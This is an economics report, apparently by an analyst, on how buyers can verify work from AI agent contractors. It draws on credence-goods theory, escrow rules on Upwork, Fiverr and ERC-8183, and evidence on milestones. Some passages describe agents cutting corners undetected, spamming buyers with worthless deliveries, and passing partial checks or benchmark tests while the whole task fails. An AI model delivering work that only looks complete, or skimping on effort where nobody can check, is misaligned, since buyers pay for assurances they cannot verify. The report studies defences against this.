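# Verifying Work from AI Agent Contractors: Lessons from Escrow, Ratings and Disputes on Freelance Platforms

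## Why buyers cannot judge the work they pay for

Freelance platforms are websites where people and firms hire strangers for short pieces of work. On Upwork, a client posts a job, by the hour or at a fixed price, and freelancers bid for it. On Fiverr, freelancers list packages with a price and the client picks one. In return for a commission, the platform introduces the two sides, holds the client's money during the work, keeps a record of the job, publishes ratings and steps in when there is a dispute. Since early 2026, several small sites and one large cryptocurrency exchange have opened similar marketplaces for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. An agent can sell its work there and order work from other agents.

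Platforms built these arrangements for people, and it is unclear how many still work when both the buyer and the contractor are software. In this report, the buyer is the person, firm or agent that orders and pays for the work, and the contractor does the work for pay. An agent contractor is an AI agent that sells work. An agent's principal is the person or organisation for whom it buys or sells.

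### One job, seen from the buyer's side

Suppose a small firm wants someone to check the login and payment code of its new web shop for security holes. It posts the job at $100, picks a contractor, and two days later receives a tidy six-page report. The contractor describes three flaws, explains how to fix each, and says there were no others.

The buyer can judge some of this. The report came on time, it is readable, and a developer at the firm can reproduce the three flaws. But the buyer cannot tell whether the contractor ever read the payment code, because someone who spent half an hour running a free scanner and writing up its output could have produced the same six pages. The firm paid mainly for the assurance that nothing else is wrong, and that assurance would be worded the same whether the contractor did two days of work or none.

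Waiting gives the firm only limited evidence of the review's quality. If the shop runs for a year without a break-in, the code may have been secure, or nobody may have tried to break in. If there is a break-in, the firm may have introduced the flaw after the review. The firm could hire a second reviewer, but that costs another $100, and the firm would have the same doubt about the second reviewer.

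Economists sort goods by when, if ever, the buyer learns how good they are. Nelson (1970), in *Information and consumer behavior*, separated search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, which the buyer can judge only by using them. Clothes are a search good and wine is an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them, or could judge only at great expense. Most jobs have qualities of all three kinds. In the security review, the buyer can check the price and promised delivery date beforehand and can tell whether the report is clear by reading it, but cannot tell how thorough it is. The buyer can judge almost everything about a logo, but almost nothing about a translation into a language they do not speak.

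*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of credence good. A car owner does not know which repair the car needs but notices whether it runs afterwards. Someone who buys tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods knows what they want but never finds out whether they got it. The security review has both problems, because the firm knows neither how deep a review its code needs nor how deep a review it received.

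This ignorance allows three kinds of cheating. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) explains them with the example of a leaking car cooler. A mechanic undertreats the customer by replacing only the gasket when the whole cooler has failed, overtreats by replacing the cooler when a new gasket would do, and overcharges by fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler. A security reviewer can do the same by running the scanner and skipping the hard part of the review, by selling a full audit of code that needed only a quick look, or by billing forty hours for five hours of work.

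The field studies they review suggest that many experts take the opportunity. In one, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In another, more than half of the repairs that mechanics made for undercover customers were unnecessary. In a third, about 45 percent of taxi drivers took at least a short detour. These studies did not cover freelancing, and researchers looking for fraud tend to pick trades with a reputation for it. Still, these are licensed or established businesses with an address, unlike most online contractors.

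### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Hidden quality harms a market before any work begins because it affects who offers to do the work. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this with used cars. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. That car is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

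The same thing can happen to reviewers. Suppose a careless review costs the contractor $50 in time and is worth nothing to the buyer, while a careful one costs $80 and is worth $120. If buyers think half of all contractors are careful, they will pay at most $60. Careful contractors would lose money at that price, so they leave, and only worthless reviews remain. Buyers will pay the $80 that careful work requires only if they believe at least two in three contractors are careful. This is called adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people keenest to buy cover tend to be those who expect to need it. Akerlof also concluded that dishonest sellers cost an economy more than the sums they cheat people out of, because they drive out honest trade.

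The other half of the problem is moral hazard, which concerns what a contractor does once hired. An able reviewer may still skip steps if nobody can tell.

Adverse selection and moral hazard both have counterparts among AI agents. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) predicts that adverse selection will be worst for new agents, because the public knows little about them and benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance on real work. The paper is less certain about moral hazard. It describes an ongoing debate over whether AI agents suffer from it, and suggests it could arise from training faults that lead to unethical behaviour or from an agent saving on computing costs. Moral hazard can also arise without any bad motive in the agent, because the principal behind an agent contractor chooses which model it runs on and how much computation it may spend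 on a job. Switching to a cheaper model after winning the contract is moral hazard in the traditional sense, and the delivered work can look the same to the buyer.

### When careful work pays

A small calculation ties these problems to the remedies that platforms use. Let P be the price of the job and c the extra cost of doing it carefully. Someone, the evaluator, decides whether to accept the work. The evaluator may be the buyer, a third person, a program or an AI model. Two probabilities describe how well the evaluator decides:

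- the detection rate d, the chance that the evaluator refuses bad work;
- the false-rejection rate f, the chance that the evaluator refuses good work.

A contractor whose work the evaluator refuses loses P, along with any deposit S put at risk on the job and the future earnings R that a refusal would cost. Write k for what even careless work costs. The contractor can then expect

careful work: (1 − f)(P + R) − fS − k − c

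careless work: (1 − d)(P + R) − dS − k

Subtracting the second line from the first, k drops out, and careful work pays if

**(d − f)(P + S + R) ≥ c**

The contractor's stake, multiplied by the difference in the probability of refusal between bad and good work, must cover the extra cost of working carefully.

Take P = 100 and c = 30, with no deposit and no future earnings at risk. An evaluator who refuses half of all bad work and a tenth of good work gives (0.5 − 0.1) × 100 = 40, which is more than 30, and careful work pays. If the evaluator catches only three bad jobs in ten, the product falls to 20 and the contractor does better by cutting corners. A deposit of 50 just repairs this, since 0.2 × 150 = 30. The weaker the evaluator, the faster the necessary stake grows:

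| d − f | Stake needed (P + S + R) | Needed on top of a price of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | nothing |
| 0.2 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 500 |
| 0 | no stake is enough | – |

In the last row, the evaluator rejects good and bad work equally often. Strictness alone does not help there, because it raises d and f together. False rejections also cost honest contractors money. With f = 0.1, a careful contractor loses an average of 5 per job from a deposit of 50, on top of the lost price. If the deposit is too large, careful contractors stay away and adverse selection returns, so a large deposit is a poor substitute for a good evaluator.

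Each freelance platform mechanism changes one or more of these terms. Escrow keeps P at stake because a third party holds the buyer's payment until somebody has judged the work. Milestones split the job into parts, each with its own payment and decision. Work logs, spot checks and AI judges can raise d, ideally without raising f as much. Ratings raise R because a bad one loses the contractor later jobs, but fake reviews or a new account lower it again. Deposits and guarantees supply S. Mediation, arbitration and juries correct some wrong decisions, whether those favor the buyer or the contractor, but somebody has to pay for them.

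The model omits some things that matter. It has only two levels of effort, while real contractors can choose among many. It penalizes the contractor only for a refusal at delivery, not for a flaw found a year later. It treats d as fixed, but a contractor who knows how the evaluator works will choose shortcuts that it misses, so d is lower in practice than in a test on ordinary bad work. Buyers can also cheat by refusing good work to keep the money, so f may be high on a platform that lets buyers decide alone. Finally, the model assumes that contractors care only about money, but the next experiment found that people often care about other things too.

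### A laboratory test

Dulleck and colleagues built a small credence-goods market in the laboratory and changed its rules one at a time. The 936 students who took part were split into groups of four sellers and four buyers, and kept their roles for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller knew which. The seller could provide a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points and cured only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which cost 6 points and cured both. A cure was worth 10 points to the buyer, and a failed treatment was worth nothing. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points.

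The experimenters varied four conditions, which made sixteen versions of the market:

- Under liability, the seller had to cure the problem.
- Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment actually provided.
- With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they learned nothing about how those sellers had treated others.
- With competition, buyers could compare four sellers' prices and choose.

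The theory in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) predicted that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market fully efficient, and that with neither the market would collapse. The results for seven of the sixteen versions are below. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Conditions in force | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Serious problems undertreated |
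|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | impossible |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |

Liability accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Verifiability should have worked as well, but it made no significant difference because of how sellers set their prices. A seller who earns the same margin on both treatments, for example by charging 6 for the cheap one and 10 for the expensive one, has no reason to choose the wrong one. Sellers under verifiability posted such prices in only about 4 percent of cases. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which looks like a fair split of the gains but leaves a margin of 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. Buyers could then see which treatment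 they had received but not whether it was the one they needed. Likewise, a firm with a complete log of its security reviewer's activity could see what the reviewer did but not whether that was enough.

Reputation brought more buyers into the market but did not make sellers treat them better. In the version with only reputation, buyers earned an average of 0.75 points, less than half of what they would have earned by staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that buyers may have become too trusting. They also compare their result with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, who found large effects of reputation in a market for experience goods, where buyers always discovered cheating. In the credence-goods market, a seller who always gave the cheap treatment went undetected whenever the buyer's problem was minor. This fits the condition above, in which R is multiplied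 by d − f.

Competition cut prices by about two points and drew in more buyers, but it did not raise efficiency without liability or verifiability. The undertreatment rate was higher than in the bare market, though the difference was not statistically significant. Across all versions, sellers who charged more for the expensive treatment undertreated less often, which gives some reason to worry when competition lowers prices and buyers cannot see quality. Reputation, competition and verifiability together did better, at 46 percent efficiency, but that was little more than half of what liability achieved alone.

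The experiment by Dulleck and colleagues is good evidence that a guarantee of sufficient quality is worth having, but it shows little about how platforms could enforce one by making contractors liable. In the laboratory, liability meant that the software removed the option of an insufficient treatment, so nobody had to detect one. Dulleck and colleagues concede that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets because it requires an outcome that outsiders can verify, and a credence good by definition has few of those. Their buyers were also better placed than the owner of the web shop, because they learned at the end of each round whether the treatment had worked.

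In the bare market, where cheating carried no penalty, 27 percent of sellers provided the appropriate treatment in every round, which the calculation in the previous section does not explain. Of the 48 sellers, 13 always provided the cheap treatment. A platform for people can therefore count on some contractors to work properly for reasons the formula leaves out. Whether agent contractors will do the same depends on how their developers trained them and what their principals tell them to do, neither of which a buyer can see.

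### Marketplaces where agents hire agents

The largest entrant so far is OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange with 150 million users, which opened a beta version of OKX AI on 30 June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), developers list agents with their services and prices in one half of the marketplace, and agents post tasks and look for a contractor in the other. Payment is in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar. Standard services cost a small sum per call, paid at once, while complex work is supposed to go through escrow. Each agent has one lasting identity, which collects its reputation across both kinds of job. In the terms of the condition, escrow keeps P at stake and the shared identity is meant to build up R.

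Escrow seems to have been planned but not yet available at the start. OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, which introduced the payment protocol for such deals, marked escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon", and *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* repeated this. GenLayer, a launch partner, is to provide the system for resolving disputes. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* reported that another partner, the security firm CertiK, was among the first sellers. Its service lets an agent check the safety of a crypto wallet or token before a transaction. An agent that buys this check and is told "safe" is in much the same position as the owner of the web shop.

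Smaller sites came first. Chiu and colleagues describe several that appeared in early 2026, after the popular open-source agent OpenClaw. ClawGig and Dotblack advertise open jobs and let agents register and list services. ClawTasks, Clawlancer, BountyBook and WORQ focus more on bounties, proposals and escrow, and WORQ also lets agents subcontract work. These sites are designed much like the human platforms, but new agents can join cheaply, verification is limited and the reputation systems are young. Buyers therefore struggle to tell a capable agent from a poor one until the agent has a long record of work.

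The same researchers simulated an agent marketplace in which language models bid for jobs. In the standard version, the contractor received a flat fee whatever the quality, so only R was at stake. When they tied payment to quality, average client utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66 across the variants they tried. When they let agents see earlier winning prices, winning bids fell from 0.71 to 0.61 of the posted budget. The first result supports putting the price at risk, and the second suggests caution about open price competition. But the simulated platform always had the true quality of the work, and the model left out verification and disputes, so the gain from performance pay is what a market might see if buyers could already judge the work.

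There is very little evidence of real use, since none of these accounts gives the number of completed jobs or the sum paid to agent contractors. The 150 million users are those of the exchange, and the trillion-dollar market that an OKX executive expects within five years, in PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), is a company forecast. Among these accounts, only *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* describes early demand, which it places in low-priced calls that agents repeat many times, such as risk checks and market data. A buyer can quickly check one price feed against another. The real test of escrow, ratings and arbitration would be long jobs whose quality stays hidden after delivery, and the evidence on such jobs still comes almost entirely from platforms where people hire people.

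## Escrow and the rule for when nobody acts

Even before quality is an issue, strangers who trade online face a risk: a buyer who pays first may never get the work, and a contractor who works first may never get paid. Under escrow, the buyer pays a third party in advance, and the third party releases the money when certain conditions hold. Those conditions also have to cover cases where somebody does nothing, because people forget or fall ill and software crashes. The default in such cases is to pay the contractor on Upwork and Fiverr, and to refund the buyer under a draft standard for jobs between AI agents.

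### A fixed-price job on Upwork

Suppose the owner of the web shop posts the $100 security review on Upwork as a fixed-price job. The owner has to deposit money before the work starts. According to Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?*, the buyer can fund the whole job or only the first milestone, with a minimum deposit of $5. Upwork charges the buyer immediately and keeps the money in an escrow account that it now calls "project funds". If a contractor starts on a milestone that the buyer has not funded, Upwork cannot help recover the payment later.

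When the report is ready, the contractor presses a button marked "Submit Work for Payment". A contractor who has already emailed the report must still press it, because only the button starts the acceptance window, the period in which the buyer may approve the work or ask for changes. The window lasts 14 days, and Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* gives the buyer four options:

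- approve the work and pay the agreed amount, or more, or less;
- request changes, in which case a new 14 days begin when the contractor resubmits;
- ask for a refund, which the contractor has seven days to accept or dispute;
- do nothing, in which case Upwork pays the contractor at the end of the 14 days.

Upwork then holds the payment for another five days to guard against fraud. A reviewer who submits work on 1 June and gets no response can withdraw the money on about 20 June.

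Upwork treats a buyer who takes no action as having approved the work, according to its *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*. A buyer who notices a problem on day 15 can do little about it. *Why was money released without my approval* explains that Upwork will contact the contractor to discuss a solution if the release was less than 30 days ago. The buyer can also ask for a refund for up to 180 days, but the contractor can refuse. A buyer who objects in time enters mediation and possibly paid arbitration, which a later section covers.

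Either side can lose money by failing to respond. According to Upwork's *Unresponsive freelancers*, a contractor who ignores a refund request for seven days loses the deposit to the buyer. If the contractor files a dispute over an unpaid milestone, the buyer must answer within five days or the contractor gets the money, according to Upwork's *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute*.

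Fiverr follows the same principle with a shorter deadline. Buyers have three days to accept a delivery, or 14 if the contractor ships something physical, and after that the order completes automatically. A buyer can extend the review by up to five days, more than once. Nobody can cancel a completed order through Fiverr's Resolution Center. Before delivery, the default favors the buyer. If the contractor has delivered nothing within 30 days of the order, Fiverr cancels it and refunds the money to the buyer's Fiverr balance. PeoplePerHour's *I am not happy with the work delivered* also describes automatic payment, which happens seven days after the invoice for small express jobs.

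### What escrow settles and what it leaves open

Escrow deals well with non-payment, because the contractor can see that the money is there before starting. It also keeps the buyer from paying a contractor who never delivers. In the condition from the previous section, (d − f)(P + S + R) ≥ c, escrow keeps the price P at stake. It does not affect the detection rate d or the false-rejection rate f, which depend on whoever reviews the report.

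On Upwork that person is normally the buyer. The owner of the web shop cannot tell how thorough the review was, so the owner either approves the tidy six-page report or lets the window lapse, and the contractor gets $100 in both cases. Upwork's payment protection would not help the owner much, because it depends on whether the delivered work matches the milestone description, and a report that lists flaws and fixes matches a description that asks for one. For the part of a job that the buyer cannot judge, d is close to zero however long the acceptance window is.

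### The same job under ERC-8183

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger on which small programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from February 2026, proposed a standard for smart contracts that handle jobs between agents. The smart contract holds the money instead of a platform. The buyer creates the job, sets the time at which it expires and names one evaluator, who can be the buyer, a third party or another smart contract that runs a check. A job is always in one of six states.

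| State | Where the money is | Who can act, and what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the buyer | The buyer funds the job (funded) or cancels it (rejected) |
| Funded | In escrow | The contractor submits work (submitted); the evaluator refuses (rejected); after the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund (expired) |
| Submitted | In escrow | The evaluator approves (completed) or refuses (rejected); after the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund (expired) |
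| Completed | With the contractor, minus any fees | Final |
| Rejected | With the buyer | Final |
| Expired | With the buyer | Final |

The contractor submits a short code that identifies the work, typically a fingerprint calculated from the file, and sends the file separately. Once the job is funded, the buyer cannot take the money back alone, which protects a contractor who has started work. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, somebody asked why the buyer could not release the money early, and the answer was that a buyer can do so by also serving as evaluator. The standard offers no appeal of the evaluator's decision.

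The important row is "submitted". After delivering work, a contractor on Upwork can wait for the money, but under ERC-8183 the buyer gets a full refund if the evaluator does nothing before the job expires. Crapis and colleagues let buyers attach extra programs, called hooks, that can block nearly every other step of a job but never the refund. This protects buyers from losing money in a stuck job, but a dishonest buyer could attach a hook that prevents approval, wait for the job to expire and recover the money. The sample code limits this by accepting only hooks that an administrator has put on a list.

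That sample code also accepts any job that expires more than five minutes after its creation. It lets an evaluator approve work after the expiry time if nobody has claimed the refund yet, so the outcome can depend on whether a late evaluator or the buyer acts first. When the operator sets a fee for evaluators, the code pays it only on approval, which gives a careless or greedy evaluator a reason to approve everything and pushes d down.

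*Accidentally built ERC-8183*, written by the operator of an agent job market, reports that the expiry time is harder to choose than it looks, because too short a time prevents careful work and too long a time leaves the buyer's money idle. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* proposed that wallets, the programs that hold a user's money, should refuse to fund any job that expires in less than a day, because jobs with short deadlines fail in ways that look like the contractor's fault.

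*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve systems and standards for agent commerce. It separated the risk of accepting bad work from the often overlooked question of whether a contractor who has done good work can get it accepted within the job's time and budget. Under ERC-8183, the contractor cannot do so if the evaluator refuses to act. None of the twelve fully guaranteed that good work would be accepted. Four gave a partial guarantee, four (including ERC-8183) gave none, and the question did not apply to the remaining four, which include systems that only authorise payments.

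### One silent evaluator, two defaults

The security review shows what each default costs. As before, the price is $100, a careful review costs the contractor $80 and is worth $120 to the buyer, and a careless one costs $50 and is worth nothing. The buyer has received the report, and whoever should judge it never answers. Leaving out fees, the two sides end up here:

| | Silence pays the contractor | Silence refunds the buyer |
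|---|---|---|
| Good work | buyer +20, contractor +20 | buyer +120, contractor −80 |
| Bad work | buyer −100, contractor +50 | buyer 0, contractor −50 |

If the contractor is paid when nobody acts, the buyer ends up paying for bad work. If the buyer is refunded instead, the contractor goes unpaid for good work, losing the full cost of the review while the buyer gets it free.

Refunding the price when the evaluator stays silent gives contractors no more reason to work carefully than paying them does. Suppose the evaluator stays silent in a share s of all jobs, whatever the quality, and otherwise rejects bad work with probability d and good work with probability f. If silence means payment, the contractor loses the price with probability (1 − s)d for bad work and (1 − s)f for good work. If silence means a refund, both probabilities rise by s. The difference is (1 − s)(d − f) either way, and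 the incentive to work carefully depends only on that difference. With a price of $100, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, a contractor who faces no silence gains $40 from working carefully, against an extra cost of $30. The gain falls to $32 at s = 0.2 and to $28 at s = 0.3, where it no longer covers the extra cost under either default.

The default does change who is willing to take the job. At s = 0.2, a careful contractor receives the price 92 percent of the time if the money goes to the contractor when nobody acts, and 72 percent of the time if it is refunded. Under the refund rule, the contractor earns an average of $72, which is less than the $80 cost, and won't take the job unless the price rises to about $111.

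Refunds have an advantage, though, because they can keep out contractors who are incapable of careful work. If the buyer's silence leads to payment, these contractors receive the price 60 percent of the time and make $10 a job on average. If it leads to a refund, they receive the price 40 percent of the time and lose $10 a job on average. At any price between $111 and $125, careful contractors would take the job under the refund rule and incapable ones would not. No such price exists when silence leads to payment, because incapable contractors break even at $83, below the $87 that careful ones need. A buyer who often fails to respond and is ready to pay more might therefore prefer refunds.

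That reasoning assumes that silence is an accident, and it fails when someone can gain from staying silent. If the buyer is also the evaluator, as ERC-8183 allows, a refund rule lets a buyer with a good report save $100 by saying nothing until the job expires. If silence instead means the contractor is paid, the buyer can save $100 only by speaking up about bad work. The loss from silence then falls on the buyer, who can end it, whereas under ERC-8183 it falls on the contractor, who has no step left to take.

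Crapis and colleagues suggest that an expired job might count slightly against the reputation of a buyer who failed to evaluate it, but they leave this to whoever runs the system. Until such penalties are common, a contractor should check the evaluator's identity and the expiry time before starting work.

One critic in the discussion of the draft gave a different reason for making payment the default: if most jobs go well, a system should handle them with little effort and concentrate on the exceptions. The standard allows this, because the evaluator can be a smart contract that approves whenever nobody objects. BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK*, a toolkit for agents on another blockchain, works this way. After the contractor submits, the buyer has a set period in which to dispute the work, and silence counts as approval. Disputes go to a panel of approved voters, and the buyer gets the money back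 if enough of them vote against the work. If the panel never reaches a verdict, the buyer can claim a refund when the job expires. A buyer who disputes everything therefore profits if the voters do not turn up, because inaction at the dispute stage again leads to a refund.

*What Happens When an Escrow Contract Expires* describes the rule on Dealwork, a marketplace for agents. There too, the money goes to the contractor if the buyer does nothing before the window closes. The parties can set that window for each job, from 24 hours to seven days.

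### Leaving the platform

Escrow protects only those who pay through it. Once a buyer and a contractor have done a few successful jobs together, the platform's commission gives them little, so both have a reason to move their payments elsewhere. Platforms try to forbid this. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, Upwork requires users who meet there to make all payments for their work together through the platform.

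*Trust and Disintermediation* (Gu and Zhu, 2021) reports a randomised trial of whether trust makes users of an online freelance marketplace leave the platform. The trial changed a feature for a random group of users, which raised trust between buyers and contractors. It ran from 13 February to 10 March 2015 with more than 10,000 people, according to its registration, *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace* (Gu and Zhu, 2018). Greater trust made buyers more likely to hire high-quality freelancers. But when trust was high enough, it also led more pairs to deal directly, which cancelled out the platform's extra revenue from the better matches. This is a problem for any platform that invests in ratings and verification, because the information that makes strangers willing to trade also helps them judge when they no longer need an intermediary.

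Clients and freelancers who take their work off the platform need an easy way to talk elsewhere as well as trust. In October 2017 the Chinese authorities blocked Skype, which many freelancers in mainland China used to reach American clients outside the platform. *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* (Gu, 2021) compared these freelancers with similar ones in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. In the six months after the block, the amount charged through the platform rose by 27.5 percent per job and the hours by 33.3 percent. Software that scored chat messages for signs that people wanted to deal directly also found fewer such signs. The effect was larger for jobs that needed a lot of communication, and larger for private clients than for businesses. Gu attributes it mainly to a change in the mix of freelancers who kept working on the platform. The figures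 come from a preliminary draft, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The total number of pairs who leave is much less certain. Gu cites a survey in which about 90 percent of transactions on a large freelance marketplace involved some direct dealing after the platform matched the two parties. Platforms cannot see payments made elsewhere, so nobody can check such a figure against records. One remedy is to charge loyal users less. The American Marketing Association's *Platform Exploitation* (2021) reports that contractors were more likely to stay when the fee fell as they completed more jobs, for example from 30 to 20 percent after ten jobs.

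Nobody has yet measured whether agents would leave as well. Suppose a buyer pays $100, of which the platform keeps $10 and the contractor gets $90. If the two deal directly at $95, each gains $5 per job. But a buyer who pays in advance without escrow risks losing the $95, so leaving makes sense only if the chance that the contractor takes the money and disappears is below about 5 percent. People seldom work this out, but an agent could do so before every order, and could also reduce the risk by paying in small amounts as the work arrives.

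Agents can communicate with very little time or effort, and Gu's result suggests that this matters. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) argues that agents that can talk to each other freely could in principle make platforms that match buyers and sellers unnecessary. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) expects such intermediaries to become less essential if agents can find and vet partners themselves. *The Agentic Economy* also argues that platforms may survive because they help people find partners, check them and resolve problems when a deal goes wrong.

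Trust between agents is also more fragile than trust between people. A human contractor who has done ten good jobs will probably bring the same skill and habits to the eleventh. But the principal behind an agent contractor can switch it to a cheaper model overnight without changing its name or record. An agent buyer that understands this has less reason to give up its protection.

Two agents that leave a marketplace to avoid its commission may not have to give up escrow, however. With a standard such as ERC-8183, they can still lock the money in a smart contract. But they lose the platform's help in a dispute, and other buyers lose the record of their jobs. This reduces R, the future earnings a contractor risks by doing bad work, across the whole market.

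### Does escrow work for agents?

Escrow carries over to AI agents with little change. The critic who wanted payment to be the default also complained that nothing about ERC-8183 was especially "agentic", since card companies do something similar for every payment. That is true, and it is a good reason to expect the mechanism to work. A program can hold money until a condition is met because doing so requires no judgement, and escrow is more useful when a contractor can appear and vanish within an hour.

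The better default is to refund the buyer if the contractor delivers nothing by the deadline, and to pay the contractor if the buyer doesn't respond after delivery. Agents make it easier to abuse either response to a buyer's silence. If the default pays the contractor, an agent contractor can send worthless files to a thousand buyers with little effort and profit from the few that are offline. *Accidentally built ERC-8183* reports that open markets without an entry filter quickly fill with low-effort submissions. If the default refunds the buyer, an agent buyer can order work from a thousand contractors and let every job expire. Buyers can protect themselves from junk by checking each delivery automatically, but contractors can do nothing to protect themselves from a silent buyer once they have delivered.

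The acceptance window can be much shorter than 14 days. An agent can test in seconds whether a file opens or a program runs, so the window only needs to allow time to repair a crashed agent or reach its principal. A day, the shortest window Dealwork allows, seems reasonable for most jobs, with a longer window for work that a person must check. The buyer should also name a second evaluator to step in if the first does not answer, because neither the buyer nor the contractor is at fault when a third party fails to respond.

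An agent can respond quickly without checking the work well. If it confirms in two seconds that the security report has six pages and lists three flaws, the buyer has responded in time, but the agent knows as little about the payment code as the owner of the web shop did. For work like that, the buyer needs either a better evaluator or an arrangement that keeps some of the contractor's money at risk after acceptance.

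## Milestones and work logs

With a single escrowed payment, the buyer makes one decision about the whole price. To spread that risk, platforms let the buyer either split the job into milestones and pay for each as it arrives, or pay by the hour and ask for a record of the hours. Developers have proposed versions of both for AI agents.

### How many milestones

Upwork advises contractors to break big projects into smaller milestones. How small depends on what it costs to check them. Suppose a job has price P and n equal milestones, and the buyer spends k on checking each one. With probability h the contractor turns out to be incapable or disappears, and the buyer loses one milestone's payment, P/n, before stopping the work. The expected cost of checks and losses together is

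**nk + hP/n**

Adding milestones raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when one more check costs as much as it saves, at k = hP/n², or n = √(hP/k).

For example, with the invented numbers P = 1,000, h = 0.2 and k = 8, hP/k is 25 and the best number of milestones is 5. The buyer spends $40 on checks and loses $40 on average, for a total of $80.

| Milestones | Cost of checks | Expected loss | Total |
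|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 200 | 208 |
| 2 | 16 | 100 | 116 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 160 | 10 | 170 |

The first few splits bring most of the saving, and splitting saves little on small jobs. For the $100 security review, with the same h and k, a second milestone lowers the total only from $28 to $26. But if a program can check a part of the $1,000 job for 8 cents, the best number of milestones is 50 and the total falls to $8.

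Besides the work of checking, a contract takes effort to negotiate and write, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They expect some tasks to be too short and routine to be worth delegating formally. A later section describes an experiment in which contracts for single tasks did not cover their overhead.

Milestones also affect the contractor's incentives. If the job ends when the buyer refuses a milestone, a contractor who cuts corners on the first of five risks that payment and the profit on the other four. That later profit adds to R, the future earnings at stake. At the last milestone, the contractor has no later payments to lose, so the buyer has reason to make that payment the largest.

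### Good parts, bad whole

The calculation assumes that a job is right if its parts are. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software by rebuilding the development history of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, many of which depended on earlier ones. When AI agents started each milestone from a correct copy of the code, they scored over 80 percent on a combined measure of adding new features and keeping old ones intact. When they had to build on their own earlier work, the best score was 38 percent, and no model fully completed more than about 13 percent of the milestones.

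The agents, which used models from early 2026, kept adding features at a steady rate, but damage to existing features accumulated. A buyer who tested only the new feature at each milestone would therefore have paid on schedule for a program that was breaking. Newer models still show a gap between partial and complete success. In Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, a ranking of agents on staged coding work, GPT-6 Astra scored 69 percent on the core measure and 16 percent on the strictest.

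Small errors can have the same effect outside programming. In an example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent had to process an expense claim across three business applications. It passed 80 percent of the checkpoints but entered one wrong date, noticed it, tried to correct it and moved on without checking the fix. The task failed, though a buyer paying by checkpoint would have owed four fifths of the price. If each of N checkpoints has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that all pass is p^N, which is 46 percent for p = 0.95 and N = 15.

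Buyers can do something about parts that don't fit:

- They can fix the joints in advance. On *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform where agents write computer-checked proofs together, agents who worked separately stated the same lemma in incompatible ways. The person leading a project now sets the exact statement of each milestone first, and a machine can check that the finished pieces combine.
- They can make later parts depend on earlier ones. The test tasks in *AgentRewind* (2026) require later deliverables to quote values that earlier stages produced while running, so an agent that skipped a stage cannot fill them in.
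- They can check the whole at the end. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that works milestone by milestone, but accepts a result only if it passes the original test of the complete task.

None of this helps with a flaw that the checks can't detect. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of the changes. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until somebody can verify each piece. That works for a program with clear functions, but splitting the security review into a login part and a payment part gives the owner of the web shop two reports that are hard to judge instead of one. If a $1,000 job goes wrong at the first of five milestones, and each check has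 a one in ten chance of exposing the fault, the buyer loses about four of the five payments on average.

### Paying for recorded hours

Under an hourly contract, the buyer pays for time. The contractor turns on a tracker in Upwork's desktop app. According to Upwork, the tracker takes about six screenshots an hour and measures keyboard and mouse activity. These records go into a work diary that the buyer can read but not edit. The buyer gets a bill every Monday for the previous week and has until Friday to dispute it, according to Upwork's *Pay for hourly contracts*.

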